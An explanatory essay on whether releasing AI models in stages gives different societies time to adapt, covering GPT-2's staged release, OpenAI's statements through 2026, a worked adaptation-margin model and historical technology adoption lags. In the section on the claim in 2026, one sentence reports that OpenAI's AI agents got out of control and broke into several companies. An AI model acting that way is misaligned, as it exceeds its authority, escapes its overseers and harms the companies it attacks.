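# Does releasing AI in stages give every society time to adapt?

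## What is the claim that staged release gives society time to adapt?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI models to the public, each more capable than the last, so that developers and society can learn from each one. It is most closely associated with OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, say that one of several reasons for the practice is to give society time to adapt. They argue that people get used to a modest system, find out what it changes, and are better prepared when a stronger one arrives. On that view, releasing a model is itself a safety measure, though many critics think the release is the dangerous part.

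A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers usually keep frontier models on computers they control and give customers access over the internet, so they can monitor how people use a model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, so in a staged release they can reverse a bad step only if they haven't yet done so.

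People use "staged release" for both iterative deployment and staged access. In iterative deployment, the public gets each new, stronger model, as with the models behind ChatGPT. Staged access means giving one model first to a chosen group, such as cyber defenders, and then to more people. The two approaches give time to different people. A bank that gets a model two months before everyone else has two months to find its own weak points, but a public release gives the bank no head start over thieves.

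### The release of GPT-2

The claim goes back to GPT-2, a language model, weak by today's standards, that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, listed the dangers as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version with 117 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full size. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model anyway, and hoped to give "the AI community" more time to discuss such systems.

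In May 2019 OpenAI named the plan "staged release" and defined it as the "gradual release of a family of models over time". Its purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and judge the effects of each release. That month OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the public and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security research. The GPT-2 release therefore combined public release in order of size with early access to the largest models for a selected group. OpenAI also published large samples of GPT-2's output, with a first analysis of how to detect it, for other researchers to build on.

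In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published that August, Solaiman (2019) and 14 co-authors wrote that staged release allows time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI judged both the stages and the research partnerships worth repeating, and found that they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. OpenAI released the full model with its weights in November. Larger language models had come out since August, but the company kept to its plan in order to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

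OpenAI had the full model from the first day, so it knew what the last step would be, and it chose to wait nine months before taking it. It expected mostly researchers to use those months. They were few enough to invite by email, and they could respond without waiting for a new law.

### From researchers to society

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman extended the claim to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand what is happening, experience the good and the bad, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. People could also work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Late in the essay, Altman wrote that slowing down might be important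 to give society enough time to adapt, even if the technical problems did not require it, a qualification that later discussion tends to skip. He therefore allowed that gradual release might not provide enough time.

Altman was still confident. "Society is capable of adapting," he told TIME that May, adding that people are smarter than many of the "so-called experts" think. A year later, in a Stanford talk transcribed by the university's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024), he said he expected that more capable models would need to be released in smaller steps than a major update every couple of years. He admitted that it was not "super obvious" how to manage that.

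In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI turned the argument into a general principle and gave a new account of its caution over GPT-2. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On its new view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

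*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, publicly disputed OpenAI's new account of the GPT-2 release. According to Brundage, the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for the caution. He wrote that none of that caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried most about how OpenAI might use the new account. He saw a burden of proof taking shape under which concerns would count as alarmist and the company would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

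The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February announcement does not mention AGI and raises concerns about spam and fake news, and the May update describes a method very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. A smaller point favours OpenAI, which refused to release the full model in February and only presented that refusal as the first of several stages in May. Altman has since taken a position between the two. In April 2026 he called the GPT-2 worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

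The disagreement over GPT-2 affects what iterative deployment means. If GPT-2 was the first case, the method includes holding back a finished model, and the developer deliberately gives society time to adapt. If holding it back was an overreaction, the method consists of releasing models, and society has only as long as the next one takes to build. Neither the 2023 essay nor the 2025 post sets a minimum gap between releases.

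### The claim in 2026

Altman (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the claim in *Our principles*, published on 26 April. He wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", by which he meant understanding it, absorbing it and working out how to go on, and that this "requires time". He placed the argument under the heading of resilience, beside defences against engineered pathogens and the use of AI to secure critical software, and said that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He had made nearly the same case in Delhi that February. According to dig.watch's transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said, "This has been working surprisingly well so far", but he offered no measure of what was working.

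Altman defended iterative deployment again on 18 November 2026, at the DealBook conference in New York, in what seems to be the latest defence by the head of a leading lab. By then, OpenAI's AI agents had got out of control and broken into several companies, and Altman described those incidents as lessons. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on The New York Times's account, he said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality. This argument defends real-world testing as a way for OpenAI to learn, and its strength doesn't depend on whether society learns anything.

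Twelve days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. In the older argument for iterative deployment, readiness is supposed to follow from release, whereas this proposal requires a kind of readiness first. But the safeguards belong to the labs, so we can learn little from them about schools, courts or hospitals.

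Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wants to give society time to adapt by slowing development itself. In September he called for pacing the advance of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and in November he outlined legislation that would include speed limits (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when society's defences needed to catch up (Altman and Pachocki 2026, *Built for broad benefit*).

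### How the steps are supposed to help

Put together, the statements assume a chain of cause and effect:

1. A developer releases a system weak enough that society can bear the harm it does, and people encounter it.
2. By using it or watching others use it, they learn what such systems can do.
3. They respond. A legislature passes a law, a school changes its exams, a bank changes how it checks who is calling.
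4. The response is in place before the next system arrives, and still works against it.

The early evidence for the chain came from the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-4 in 2023, and that year TIME said Altman had been right so far, citing high-priority AI initiatives announced by the American and British governments and a plan by the G7 group of wealthy democracies to coordinate on guardrails. This is decent evidence that a public release can get a government's attention. It covers only the start of the third link, since announcing an initiative is much easier than passing a law that works.

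OpenAI itself described a problem with the second link in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company observed that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search", and called the gap between how people use AI and what it can do "immense". A person can use a chatbot every day for three years and still have an outdated idea of what AI can do.

The fourth link depends on successive systems resembling each other. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit this pattern. The first link is also less secure than it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries that leading labs will stop releasing anything close to the models they use internally, so that the public would miss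 whole steps. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

Time to adapt is only one of three reasons that OpenAI gave for iterative deployment in 2025. The company also wants to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It could do both without society adapting at all. Suppose OpenAI notices that fraudsters are using a model to write phishing emails, and trains the next model to refuse. OpenAI has learned something and its product is safer, but police, banks and customers are no better prepared for a rival's model that does not refuse. Similarly, a student who gets a good AI tutor a year earlier benefits even if her school changes nothing. So evidence that OpenAI's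 models have become harder to misuse, or that hundreds of millions of people find them useful, supports iterative deployment but not the claim that it gives society time to adapt. Defenders often move between the reasons, as Altman did between April and November 2026, which makes it easy to mistake success on one for success on all three.

### Adoption and adaptation

Adoption means starting to use a technology, while adaptation means changing laws, skills, institutions or defences so that the technology does less harm or more good. For example, Altman and Pachocki say in a footnote that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads around them.

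Adopting a technology is different from adapting to it. A town where half the families have bought cars, but which has no speed limit and no crossing in front of the school, has adopted the car without adapting to it. A village on a main road may have adapted to cars even though nobody there owns one. Other people's cars come through every day, so parents have taught their children to look both ways and the council has put up a barrier.

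Using a technology can help people adapt to it, and Altman's argument relies on this when he speaks of people experiencing AI for themselves. But a count of users measures only adoption, which is the first step toward adapting. Altman told his audience in Delhi that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. That figure doesn't show how Indian courts, schools or banks had responded.

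### One society or many

"Society" is singular in nearly all of these statements. It was described as able to adapt in 2023, as needing time to adapt in 2025, and as having to contend with each new level of capability in 2026. OpenAI did use the plural in 2025, when it wrote that "societies" will have to decide democratically about trade-offs, and Altman and Pachocki used it when discussing the history of the car. In the passages about time, however, "society" is a single entity that either has enough time or does not.

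Countries appear mostly as rivals or as claimants to a fair share. In 2023 Altman asked how to distribute AI's benefits and access to it fairly, and warned of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. In 2025 OpenAI worried that authoritarian states might harness AGI more effectively than democracies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future* said that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. Altman and Pachocki come closest to admitting that a technology arrives at different times in different places when they say that many of electricity's benefits "reached people unevenly", but their example is a rural American town in the 1920s.

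OpenAI's 2019 announcement, its 2023 and 2025 statements, and Altman's April 2026 principles do not mention that a model might reach one country later than another, or that one country might need longer to respond to it. TIME's examples of successful adaptation in 2023 came from the United States, Britain and the G7. In Delhi, Altman praised how quickly India was adopting AI, then returned to what "society" needs without asking whether India would need the same amount of time as the United States.

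## What would have to be true for staged release to buy time, and for whom?

Testing Altman's argument about time requires knowing when a society learned what was coming, when it was ready, and when the harm arrived. It also requires some agreement about what being ready means. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". They take the idea from climate policy, where mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

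They split the path from AI to damage into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a dangerous way, that use does an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two stages change the AI or who can get it. Adaptation works on the last three. Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fake messages tailored to one recipient, in order to break into a company's systems. The company can adapt in three ways:

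- **Avoid** the dangerous use. The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to.
- **Defend** against the initial harm. It trains staff to spot fake emails, and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** the wider effects. If the company makes weapons, it can keep some false documents on its servers, to mislead a foreign state that buys the stolen files.

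The company could do all of this without using AI itself.

Bernardi and colleagues class staged release as a measure that affects how AI spreads, so it is not adaptation on this definition. They recommend it because it gives society "more time to implement adaptations". If a developer delays a launch by six months, whether that helps society adapt depends on what people do in that time.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They expect the last step to be difficult because people may not share an understanding of the problem, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after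 its dangers were common knowledge. The paper mostly treats "society" as one unit, as OpenAI does, but in practice each country's ministries, banks and schools go through the cycle at their own speed.

### The adaptation margin

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this work the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time between a capability appearing in frontier models and appearing in widely available ones, when people know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier.

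Developers can buy only a limited amount of time by staging a release. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) found in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and algorithms keep making a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Even if the first developer never releases its model, others will eventually be able to afford to build an equivalent.

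A buffer of two years might be plenty for a bank and too short for a parliament. Subtracting the time a society needs to respond gives the adaptation margin:

*adaptation margin = date the harm arrives − date a usable warning arrives − time needed to respond*

A positive margin means the society is ready before the harm arrives, while a negative one means the harm comes first and shows how long the society goes unprotected. Fire engineers do the same subtraction. Hopkin, Hopkin and Spearpoint define a building's safety margin as the time people have to escape safely minus the time they need. The same smoke may leave a wide margin for office workers and none for hospital patients who can't walk.

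*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind fast-changing capabilities, and considers this arguably a problem already. Adoption lag, by contrast, is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country.

A warning is usable once someone with the power to act can tell from it what to prepare for. How much evidence that takes is a matter of judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society vulnerable. A ministry that waits for good crime statistics may write a better law, but it will have less time left to prepare.

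When a harm reaches a population depends on whether people there must use the technology to be harmed. Harm through use reaches only populations that use the technology. Pupils can learn less by letting a chatbot do their homework, for example, only if they have a chatbot. Harm without use comes from other people's use of the technology. A fraudster in one country can clone a voice and ring a grandmother in another who has never used AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an estimate of 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound. For now, any harm that generative AI does to them comes from other people's use of it.

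AI can harm people who don't use it, but only through something they use or depend on. A fraudster can't call someone who has no phone, and the same document estimates that 3.7 billion people do not use the internet. But their banks, hospitals and power companies may well be online, so attacks on those could still harm them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer releases a weak model at month 0 and a dangerous one at month 24. Country A adopts each at once. It notices the problem after 3 months and needs 15 more to respond, so it is ready at month 18. Country B notices after 18 months and needs 36 more, so it is ready at month 54. B also adopts AI 60 months late, so its own people start using the dangerous model at month 84.

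| | Harm arrives | Usable warning | Time to respond | Margin | Margin without the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, either kind of harm | 24 | 3 | 15 | +6 | −18 |
| Country B, harm through use | 84 | 18 | 36 | +30 | +6 |
| Country B, harm without use | 24 | 18 | 36 | −30 | −54 |

The last column has no weak model, so the dangerous model is the first warning anyone gets. Both countries take as long to notice as before, but they start 24 months later, so every margin falls by 24 months.

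Staging therefore gives both countries the same extra time, but only Country A goes from unprepared to prepared because of it. Country B would have been ready for harm through use anyway. Country B prepares too late for harm without use even with the weak model, and later still without it. Throughout this example, staged release gives every society time, but not enough time for all of them.

A negative margin can still be worth improving. If the harm is fraud, leaving Country B unprotected for 30 months instead of 54 means two fewer years of stolen savings. But if the harm is irreversible, the shorter gap may not help at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, raises a similar objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent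 chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they can build it without that result, instead of working things out as they go.

A society that is slow to respond may still be protected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that safeguards may be adequate even when the interval between important capability changes is shorter than the time needed to respond, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. For example, if Country B's banks already ring customers back before a large transfer, they have part of a defence against cloned voices before voice cloning becomes available.

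The example so far assumes that Country B learns by watching others and notices the problem 42 months before it starts using AI. Suppose instead that its officials notice the problem only when their own citizens start using the weak model, at month 60. B's margin then drops from +30 to −12 months for harm through use, and from −30 to −72 months for harm without use.

To state the general pattern, let *G* be the gap between the two models, *L* the adoption lag, *N* the time a country takes to notice a problem abroad, and *R* the time it needs to respond.

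| | Learns by watching others | Learns only from its own use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through use | *G* + *L* − *N* − *R* | *G* − *R* |
| Harm without use | *G* − *N* − *R* | *G* − *L* − *R* |

A long adoption lag gives a country more time to adapt only if the country learns from others' experience and the harm requires local use. If the country learns only from its own use, the lag delays the warning and such harm equally, so it adds no time. When harm can occur without local use, the lag never helps, and a country that learns only from its own use loses time equal to the full lag. The lags for electricity and telephones ran to decades in some countries, so *L* can easily be the largest number in the table.

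### Does a weaker model give a usable warning?

The 24 months in the example give people time to adapt only if they can learn something about the dangerous model from the weak one. Pilz and colleagues note that although a model's measured performance improves continuously, its capabilities may emerge abruptly. If the weak model can't find flaws in software at all, its users learn little about the attacks that the next one will make possible, so releasing it first does little to help them prepare for those attacks. OpenAI's case relies on smoother progress. In 2025 it said it was an advantage for safety that models had been "growing in usefulness steadily over the years". Both accounts could be right about different capabilities, so a good record of adapting to phishing is little evidence about biological weapons.

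Smaller steps ought to help, as Trager argued, but they may also make people less likely to react. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post that argues for halting frontier AI development, lists what an event needs to provoke action. It has to come early enough, make a strong impression, surprise people and be blamed on AI, and a workable policy has to be available. It should also be sudden. Otherwise society may get used to each new normal, which the post calls "frog boiling". The post warns that AI-assisted cyberattacks could become steadily more frequent and severe without ever creating a shared moment of alarm.

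The post is about what would make governments restrain AI development, which is a high bar for any warning to meet. A bank can tighten its checks after a routine monthly report, but a legislature with other priorities is more likely to need a shock before it acts. The small steps that suit the bank may therefore leave the legislature's warning date much later than the release date.

Some critics doubt that even a clear warning would be enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that people might respond minimally or in a way that backfires, citing the poor handling of COVID. If that is right, *R* has no upper limit for some harms, and no gap between models is long enough. Road safety is a more hopeful precedent. Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians with reducing pedestrian deaths in Britain.

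A usable warning can come from tests of a model, even without a public release. In the safety documentation for its Deep Research tool, OpenAI reported that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner treats results like these as the start of the adaptation buffer for that capability. Governments could begin preparing based on the tests, whether or not the public could use the model.

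Published tests will matter more if, as Patel fears, developers keep their strongest models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information". If labs do keep these models internal, outsiders who wait for a release would be warned late.

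### A warning is not a head start

Supporters of public release can reply that *R* isn't fixed, since each new model also helps people respond faster. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines this for software security with a mathematical game. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build something that exploits it.

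When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's expected loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. When the defender got Mythos Preview first, with the attacker one model behind, the loss fell to 9.47 and the frequency to 0.26. A stronger model speeds up writing and testing a patch, but Landolt and colleagues assume that the patch takes nine weeks to reach all users however good the model is. Much of adaptation probably has a slow part like this, such as waiting for a parliamentary timetable or a school year.

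The capability figures in the game come from a panel of five experts simulated by an AI model, so the results show a mechanism but not the size of its effect. The game also leaves out anything the defender might have learned from earlier models, which is the main benefit claimed for iterative deployment. Still, it shows how early access can protect defenders in cases where a public release would, at best, warn them about the next model.

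Even a head start can be close to worthless. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the chance that a selected defender has protection running before an adversary obtains an equivalent model by some other route, and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

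*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In Commey's model, if defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, a one-year window succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Extending the window indefinitely would barely help, because the chance of success can't exceed one in nine at these rates. With the paper's baseline rates, under which defenders take about five months and adversaries just over a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Commey chose all of these rates for illustration, so neither percentage is a forecast.

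The formula also allows for uncertain dates, which the example of Countries A and B does not. A real country has a range of possible margins, so it may have a large chance of being late even if its expected margin is +6 months. Commey adds that early access for a selected group can substitute for broad access only if the group's coverage and speed are similar to those of everyone exposed. Early access for companies in Country A protects Country B to the extent that B runs the software those companies fix and installs the fixes.

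### The missing comparison

The column for margins without the weak model is easy to fill in for invented countries, but nobody can observe those margins for real ones, because they depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its models private. Other things would have changed too. Rivals might have released similar models on the same schedule, in which case one developer's restraint would have changed very little. Or the dangerous model might have taken longer to arrive without early releases to attract money and competitors.

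The second possibility can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer never releases the weak model but publishes alarming test results at month 6, and that the dangerous model arrives at month 36 instead of month 24. Country A notices the results at month 9 and is ready at month 24, which gives it a margin of +12 months, twice its margin under staged release. Country B's margin for harm without use improves from −30 to −24 months. To tell whether staged release bought time, we would need to know how much of the warning came from the release and how much sooner the release made the dangerous model arrive.

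OpenAI has acknowledged that people in the field interpreted the launch of ChatGPT in opposite ways, calling it a "Rorschach test". Those who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump thought the launch was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. No one could tell from the launch itself which group was right.

Even the harms are hard to attribute to AI. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's causal role is often indirect and diffuse, much more so than in the cases of smoking or climate change. If losses from phishing fall, the bank's new checks may have worked, or the criminals may have moved to other crimes. So a year with little harm doesn't show whether a country prepared well or got lucky.

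Bernardi and colleagues suggest evaluating particular measures with controlled trials and natural experiments. A company could train half its staff to recognise AI-written phishing and compare them with the other half. That would show whether the training works, but not whether the company would have started it without a public release. A closer test of staging would compare countries that faced the same harm on the same date but got their warnings at different times, though countries that notice early may also be richer or better governed. Another would compare two harms within one country, only one of which earlier models had foreshadowed. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter article, warns of both harmful deployments and harmful regulation "without a strong empirical case either way", and that seems an accurate description of the evidence on the narrower question of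 staging.

Response times are difficult to measure too. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing the capacities that make a society resilient, including its ability to cope with shocks and to change. This could show which countries are likely to respond slowly, but a capacity score would still have to be converted into a response time in months.

### What would count as evidence

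Commey recommends that anyone reviewing a release estimate its effects separately for each relevant population. The claim about time needs the same treatment, because it could hold for Country A and fail for Country B. These observations would support it for a given country:

- A law, a bank's security check or a change to exams dates from after a weaker model's release and before the stronger one's, and the people responsible cite the weaker model as their reason.
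- The measure still works against the stronger model, so the people it covers suffer less than similar people it doesn't cover.
- In a country that adopts late, officials act on what they see abroad before many of their own citizens use AI.

These would count against it:

- Most responses come after the harm.
- The harm comes from a capability that no earlier public model had.
- Officials who did prepare in time were acting on published tests or leaks. This would be a case for publishing information, which a developer can do without releasing a model.
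- New models arrive faster than the relevant institutions can respond, and each one defeats the measures aimed at the last.
- A country that hardly uses AI suffers the harm as early as heavy users do, and goes unprotected for longer.

The number of people using AI doesn't belong in either list, because a jump in users in Country B could mean that officials are finally getting their warning or that harm through use has come earlier than expected.

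## How long did electricity, telephones and the internet take to reach different countries?

In the worked example, Country B's 60-month delay in adopting AI was invented, but economists have estimated real adoption lags for dozens of technologies. The average lag is about half a century for electricity and the telephone, and about six years for the internet. Economists inferred these lags from how use grew after each technology arrived in a country, not from records of its first use, so their reliability depends on that method.

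### How economists measure the delay

The older way to measure the spread of a technology is to count who has it. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in the American Midwest, using the share of corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. Plotted over time, such a share usually traces an S. It stays low while a few enthusiasts try the technology, climbs steeply as most people follow, and levels off when only the hold-outs remain. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the usual formula:

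*Y* = *δ*₁ / (1 + *e*^(−(*δ*₂ + *δ*₃*t*)))

Here *Y* is the share of potential adopters who have the technology in year *t*, and *δ*₁ is the share at which the curve levels off. A larger *δ*₃ means faster spread, and *δ*₂ moves the curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its final level in the year −*δ*₂/*δ*₃, so the gap between two countries' midpoints is roughly the number of years one trails the other.

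Measuring the share of adopters works for hybrid corn because a field either has the new seed or doesn't. With electricity, this measure counts a family with one light bulb the same as a family with a fridge, a heater and a washing machine. A country's electricity use can also keep growing long after every house has a connection, while the share of adopters must level off. Calculating that share also requires surveys of individual firms or households, which few countries have for the nineteenth century.

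Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, avoided both problems by using national totals, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity or steamship tonnage. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they estimated an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption.

If you plot the logarithm of telephone lines relative to GDP over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape but sit in different places. A country's curve is further to the right if telephones arrived later, and lower down if the country uses fewer telephones than others, given its income and when telephones arrived. Comin and Hobijn used the sideways shift to estimate the adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, later used the downward shift as well, to measure intensity of use.

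In the working version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) write the curve as:

*m* = *β*₁ + *y* + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃[(*μ* − 1) ln(*t* − *T*) − (1 − *α*)(*y* − *l*)] + *ε*

- *m* is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country has in year *t*, for instance its telephone lines.
- *β*₁ is a constant for each country and technology. It moves the whole curve up or down, and it absorbs differences in units, equipment prices and general productivity.
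- *y* is the logarithm of GDP, since a bigger economy uses more of most things.
- *β*₂*t* is a steady trend, the same in every country, that comes from better versions and cheaper equipment.
- *T* is the year the technology arrived, which is the year of invention plus the adoption lag. ln(*t* − *T*) therefore depends on how long the country has had it.
- *y* − *l* is the logarithm of GDP per person. Wages are higher in richer countries, which makes services that use the technology more expensive and reduces demand for them.
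- *β*₃ sets how strongly demand responds to these costs. Comin and Hobijn fixed *μ* at 1.3 and *α* at 0.3, using American evidence on firms' markups and labour's share of income.
- *ε* is whatever the rest of the equation fails to explain.

The lag can be inferred from how sharply the curve bends. The slope of ln(*t* − *T*) is 1/(*t* − *T*), which is large just after a technology arrives in year *T* and then shrinks. Suppose one country got telephones in 1900 and another in 1940. In 1950 the slopes are 1/50 and 1/10. By 1960 they are 1/60 and 1/20, so the second country's slope has halved and the first's has fallen by only a sixth. An economist with only those ten years of data could tell which country had started more recently, even if both had the same number of telephones.

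The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimate that merchant ships with steam or motor engines arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan started later than Argentina but ended up with more shipping, so its curve is further to the right and higher. The equation fits Japan badly because it doesn't account for the Second World War, which destroyed nearly all of the Japanese merchant fleet.

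Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and *β*₃ from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and applied the results to every other country. They also assumed that a country's lag behind the newest version of a technology stays constant. If a country was catching up, the estimated lag will mostly reflect how far behind it was at the start.

Intensity of use comes from the constant, *β*₁. Comin and Mestieri separate the part of it that is specific to one technology in one country from the part that affects the whole economy. A tax on equipment, a lobby that limits a rival technology, a shortage of credit, or a lack of roads for cars can all keep intensity low. To explain why incomes had diverged, they applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 42 years, and countries outside the West used the technologies about 47 percent as intensively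 as Western ones. Over two centuries, the differences in lags shrank while the differences in intensity grew.

### Usage lags

A usage lag is a simpler measure that needs no model. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, define it as the number of years since the United States last used a technology as much per person as another country does now. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. When the matching American level falls between the figures for two recorded years, they estimate the date by drawing a straight line between those figures.

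Uruguay's 41 years doesn't say when electricity reached Uruguay. A country can have a long usage lag because the technology came late, because only a few people have it, or because everyone has it and uses little. Nor is there any adjustment for income, which the other method includes. The average usage lags were:

| Technology | Year measured | Countries | Mean usage lag (years) | Years since invention |
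|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1950 | 99 | 46 | 68 |
| Electricity | 1970 | 124 | 52 | 88 |
| Electricity | 1990 | 127 | 58 | 108 |
| Telephone lines | 1970 | 108 | 63 | 94 |
| Cellphones | 2002 | 145 | 8 | 29 |
| Internet | 2002 | 123 | 9 | 19 |

The average country was 12 years further behind the United States in electricity in 1990 than in 1950. A country that made no progress would have fallen 40 years further behind, so the average country in effect covered about 28 years of American electrification in those 40 years, though the later average includes more countries.

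In 1970, countries with an electricity lag of more than 50 years generated too little electricity to keep one 60-watt bulb lit for each person.

The internet's short lag is weak evidence that it spread faster, because a usage lag can't be longer than the time since the technology's invention. In 2002 the internet was 19 years old and its mean lag was 9 years, nearly half its age. Electricity's lag in 1990 was a similar share, at 58 years out of a possible 108. Comin and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether newer technologies were spreading faster or were just young. Cellphones are better evidence of faster spread. When they were 29 years old, their mean lag was 8 years, and 32 of the 145 countries used them more than the United States did.

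Countries that lag in one technology tend to lag in others, even decades later. The correlation between a country's electricity lag in 1950 and its internet lag in 2002 is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A country's speed of adoption relative to others can still change. Comin and Hobijn found that Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt inventions from before 1950. Those four economies adopted later inventions about as fast as rich countries did. Latin America went from faster than average to slower.

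### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars to the older data. The adoption lag averages 41 years across the technologies, ranging from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks.

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with a usable estimate | Mean adoption lag (years) | 10th to 90th percentile (years) | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
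|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 | 1 to 92 | 28 |
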